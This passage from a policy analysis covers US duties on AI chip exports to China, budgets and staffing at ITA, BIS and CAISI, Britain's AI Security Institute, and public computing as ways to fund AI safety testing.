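The US government takes 25 percent of the value of certain AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell to China. In August 2025 the two companies reportedly agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. According to Meeks, Trump later asked for 50 percent on the H200, and Huang negotiated this down to 25 percent.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import duty. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, chips made in Taiwan go first to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the duty is charged, and then to China. Chips that stay in the United States to build up its technology industry are exempt. In The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks said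 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had warned the company that it could not legally just hand over its profits.

The proceeds go to the Treasury, according to Techzine's *US introduces AI chip tariffs and skims revenue from Nvidia and AMD*. Like most federal revenue, they can then fund whatever Congress chooses, and no share is reserved for AI safety.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). If all of them were sold at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the duty would raise $6.6 billion. One percent of that would provide $66 million for safety research.

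Actual sales have been far smaller. A US commerce official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia has since stopped these sales. If it sold 10,000 chips at the assumed price, the duty would raise $75 million, and 1 percent of that would pay for two or three researchers.

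Proposals to reserve this duty for safety research are hard to find, but Congress has reserved customs money for a specific purpose before. Since 1935 the Department of Agriculture has received a sum equal to 30 percent of customs receipts, mainly to support farmers and food programmes.

The economist Charles I. Jones raised the broader option of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). A tax on all chips would bring in money even when sales to China stop. A 1 percent tax would raise $100 million on every $10 billion of sales. It would also make compute slightly more expensive for safety groups, so the government would have to return some of the money to them or exempt the chips they use.

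Funding safety research through a tax on exported chips alone would give domestic buyers a small advantage, but it would make safety researchers' income depend on foreign sales. A government that restricted chip exports for safety reasons would also be cutting its own safety budget. Taxing both domestic and foreign chip sales would reduce that conflict.

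## Government staff, budgets and public computing

Within the US Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration (ITA) helps American companies sell AI abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licences, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If AI exports give ITA and BIS more work, the department could give them staff or money that CAISI would otherwise have had.

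### What each agency does in an export

Suppose a group of companies wants to sell a ministry in Malaysia a data centre with American chips and an American model. ITA reviews the package, and its commercial officers introduce the companies to the ministry. BIS decides whether the chips may leave the United States. Its engineers work out how powerful the data centre would be, and its agents check who owns the buyer and who will use the machines.

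CAISI has no fixed role in such a sale, but its tests can inform a decision to restrict a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days before the controls, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

All three agencies can use people who understand AI chips, secure networks and the behaviour of models. A security engineer who judges how well a consortium protects its model could also test whether a model can break out of a sealed computer. Most of ITA's work needs skills that a testing centre has little use for, such as knowing how a foreign ministry buys software.

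| Agency | Funding, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITA | $562m | $420m | 1,297 in 2026 |
| BIS | $235m | $450m | 585 funded positions in 2024; 1,077 requested for 2027 |
| CAISI | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | $28m | About 40 (estimate) |

The US fiscal year starts in October. ITA's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service* (2026) and exclude up to $20 million a year in fees from companies. BIS's funding figures come from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the positions BIS wants come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The 2024 staffing figure is from GAO, Congress's auditor, which also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

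CAISI's staff number is a rough estimate. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

### Has anything moved between them?

The U.S. administration's budget request for 2027 would increase funding for both BIS, by $215 million, and CAISI, by $17 million, even though it would cut $993 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that contains CAISI. About two thirds of NIST's cut would come from removing local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget, according to figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Another $175 million would come from ending a programme that advises small manufacturers. NIST's laboratories would lose $115 million.

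The request would also cut export promotion, taking $150 million from ITA's Global Markets unit, whose officers abroad are supposed to offer the designated AI packages to foreign buyers. The administration requested the same total for ITA, $420 million, a year earlier, but Congress gave the agency $562 million. According to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House's bill for 2027 would also cut ITA's export programmes.

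These documents record no transfer of money or staff from CAISI to ITA or BIS. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. BIS's funding, however, rose from $190 million in 2025, the figure in the Commerce Department's *FY2026 Presidents Budget Request Control Table* (2025), to $235 million in 2026.

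BIS's growth took money from CAISI only if Congress would otherwise have spent some of that $45 million on testing. That seems unlikely, because Congress funds the two through separate accounts and the main limit on a recent bill to strengthen CAISI was unrelated to exports. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped the bill's sponsors from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling.

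Most of the new money for BIS would also go to people who could not test models. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement staff from 299 to 669 positions. The licensing side would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts. CAISI might compete for some of those 38, but not for most of the special agents in enforcement. The commerce secretary argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). BIS imposed $324 million of penalties in 2025, more than its budget, but fines normally go to the Treasury and would not pay for tests.

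The clearest movement of staff out of CAISI is to the White House. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said in November that officials had been asked to report there informally. By then the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. None of this shows that the three officials are working on exports, but it does leave fewer senior people to run tests.

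Export work can also grow inside CAISI without appearing in any budget line. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre, including to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The centre's page on NIST's website adds guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Gates and Szakal name global adoption of American AI among the purposes of the extra $17 million. An evaluator who spends a month on a foreign standards committee has moved from testing to something close to export promotion without changing jobs. Some of that work may still help safety if the committee adopts better tests.

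### Seventy-eight applications and a new licence

The American AI Exports Program has given officials 78 technical applications to process. In July, the International Trade Administration (ITA) promised to review each one fully and consult other agencies before the commerce secretary decided. The first 33 designations came 20 weeks after the application window closed. ITA has also set up a new office, which its *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting this technology.

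Part of each review covers the package's cybersecurity, which requires skills that CAISI also needs. If each application took one security specialist two weeks, a figure chosen only for illustration, all 78 would take 156 weeks of work, or about eight specialists for the full 20 weeks. CAISI would lose nearly a fifth of its estimated staff for that period if the department borrowed the specialists from it, but nobody if ITA hired contractors or used its own staff. The published review criteria don't specify which agency supplies the specialists.

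The November rule on overseas data centres adds work at BIS. Officials have to decide licence applications case by case, finding out who ultimately controls a data centre's customers and how much computing power those customers get. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned companies in five higher-risk countries need no licence but must report every month, so officials also have to read those reports. Holland & Knight list further licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates and for chips from designers that Washington has not approved. The rule also abolished an older worldwide licence requirement, but that saves little work because BIS never enforced it.

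If 200 operators applied within the rule's 90-day deadline and each application took an engineer a week to review (both numbers are invented), BIS would need about 15 engineers for all 90 days. The 38 it has asked for are unlikely to arrive in time, because Congress must first fund them and BIS must then recruit them. A cloud executive complained in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that the 90 days had started and nobody knew how to apply.

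An overworked licensing office has opposing effects on safety research. It delays exports, which leaves more chips for other buyers, including those who rent them to universities. But it also gives the department a reason to borrow technical staff wherever it can. The department's testing centre has about 40 people, so lending even a few would matter.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, a little under $90 million. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios agree once the American loan is included. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

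More funding seems to produce better results. Transformer found that, in published reports on their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not list, and the administration had stopped it from publishing its own assessments in June.

Britain also spends far more on AI growth than on the institute. Its 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion over several years for the government's AI plan, much of it for computing and adoption. Up to £500 million, or about seven and a half years of the institute's budget, was for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British AI companies. Britain's export credit agency can support up to £80 billion of trade, but that includes aircraft and much else besides AI, and most of it is loans and guarantees that the government expects to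 recover. The British case shows that a government can promote the industry and still fund a testing institute well, though the institute might have received more without the growth spending.

### Computing time without a market price

Governments can also protect researchers from high rental prices by giving them time on public machines. The largest in Britain is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 units, each with a graphics processor from the same generation as the H100. Running all year, all 5,448 would provide 47.7 million GPU-hours. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, allocates time through calls for proposals. When the government announced the machine, it promised the AI Security Institute priority access.

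The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024, using time on existing government supercomputers and credits donated by companies. Researchers submit short proposals, and reviewers match the successful ones to a machine or a cloud provider. The first round, announced that May, supported 35 projects.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first themes, but this did not guarantee the field a fixed number of computing hours. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. The credits give access to OpenAI's models but not to their weights.

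The headline figures for the two programmes are usually the number of chips in Bristol and the number of projects in the United States. Neither shows how much computing time applicants requested but were refused. Refused time would be the best measure of the shortage, though it would need correcting because people who pay nothing for computing tend to ask for more than they need. Officials could use a count of the hours refused to safety projects to judge whether those projects need a reserved share.

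A public allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth about $29,500 at the late November price of $2.95 for an H100. The comparison is approximate because a GH200 differs from an H100 in the processor and memory that accompany the graphics chip. The university group in the earlier examples could rent 20,300 hours with its $60,000, so the allocation would increase its computing time by about half.

The public allocation also reduces the effect of a price rise. If foreign demand raised rents by a quarter, the hours the group could rent would fall by a fifth, to 16,300, but its total including the allocation would fall by only 13 percent, from 30,300 to 26,300. The drawbacks are that the group must wait for a decision and may be refused, which matters if it wants to test a model before release.

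### What a government could do, and the cost

The simplest measure is to pay for more testing. IFP estimates that CAISI could do a minimal version of its assigned work for $26 million a year and all of it for $84 million. The administration's request of $28 million would cover the minimal version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill on CAISI, said at a House hearing that it really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. Money alone would not fill the posts quickly, because AI companies pay more.

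IFP's full version would spend roughly $5.7 million of its $84 million on computing, if its percentages apply to the whole budget. At H100 prices, that would buy 1.9 million GPU-hours, or 4 percent of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year.

| Measure | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI at the requested level | $17m more than its base budget |
| CAISI at IFP's full level | $69m more than its funding with the loan |
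| Separate specialists for export reviews | About $1m for 78 applications |
| A tenth of a machine like Isambard-AI for safety | No new cash; about $14m of time taken from other research |
| The same hours rented commercially | About $14m |
| The full National AI Research Resource | About $430m |

The last figure, $2.6 billion over six years, is a 2023 estimate from the task force that designed the resource. The resource would serve all fields of AI research, so safety groups would gain only what they won in competition or what the government reserved for them.

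Reserving a tenth of Isambard-AI would cost the Treasury little, but the medical or climate researchers who would have used those 4.8 million GPU-hours a year would have to go elsewhere. Renting the same number of hours would avoid displacing them, and the extra demand, equivalent to 545 chips, is too small to affect market prices. However, the rental bill would rise with chip prices unless the government signed a multi-year contract. Buying a new machine would give the most protection once it was running, but the government would have to wait for chips alongside other buyers.

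Exporters could pay for part of this. A charge of $500,000 on each of the 33 designated consortia would raise $16.5 million, almost the whole increase requested for CAISI, but the Constitution bans taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it did not fairly match the services that exporters used. A fee for the actual cost of a review would be easier to defend. If a review took two weeks of a specialist's time, the fee would be about $13,500 per application. That would pay for separate reviewers and keep CAISI's staff on testing, but it would leave nothing for research.

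IFP points out that existing law also allows other agencies to buy evaluation work from CAISI. If BIS paid for every technical assessment it needed, CAISI could hire staff to replace the hours spent on them, and the invoices would show how much of its time went to exports. Without new hires, CAISI would receive the money but the tests would still go undone. The department could start by having technical staff in all three agencies record the hours they spend on export reviews, licences and model tests. This would cost little and would reveal any transfer of staff time that doesn't appear in the budgets.
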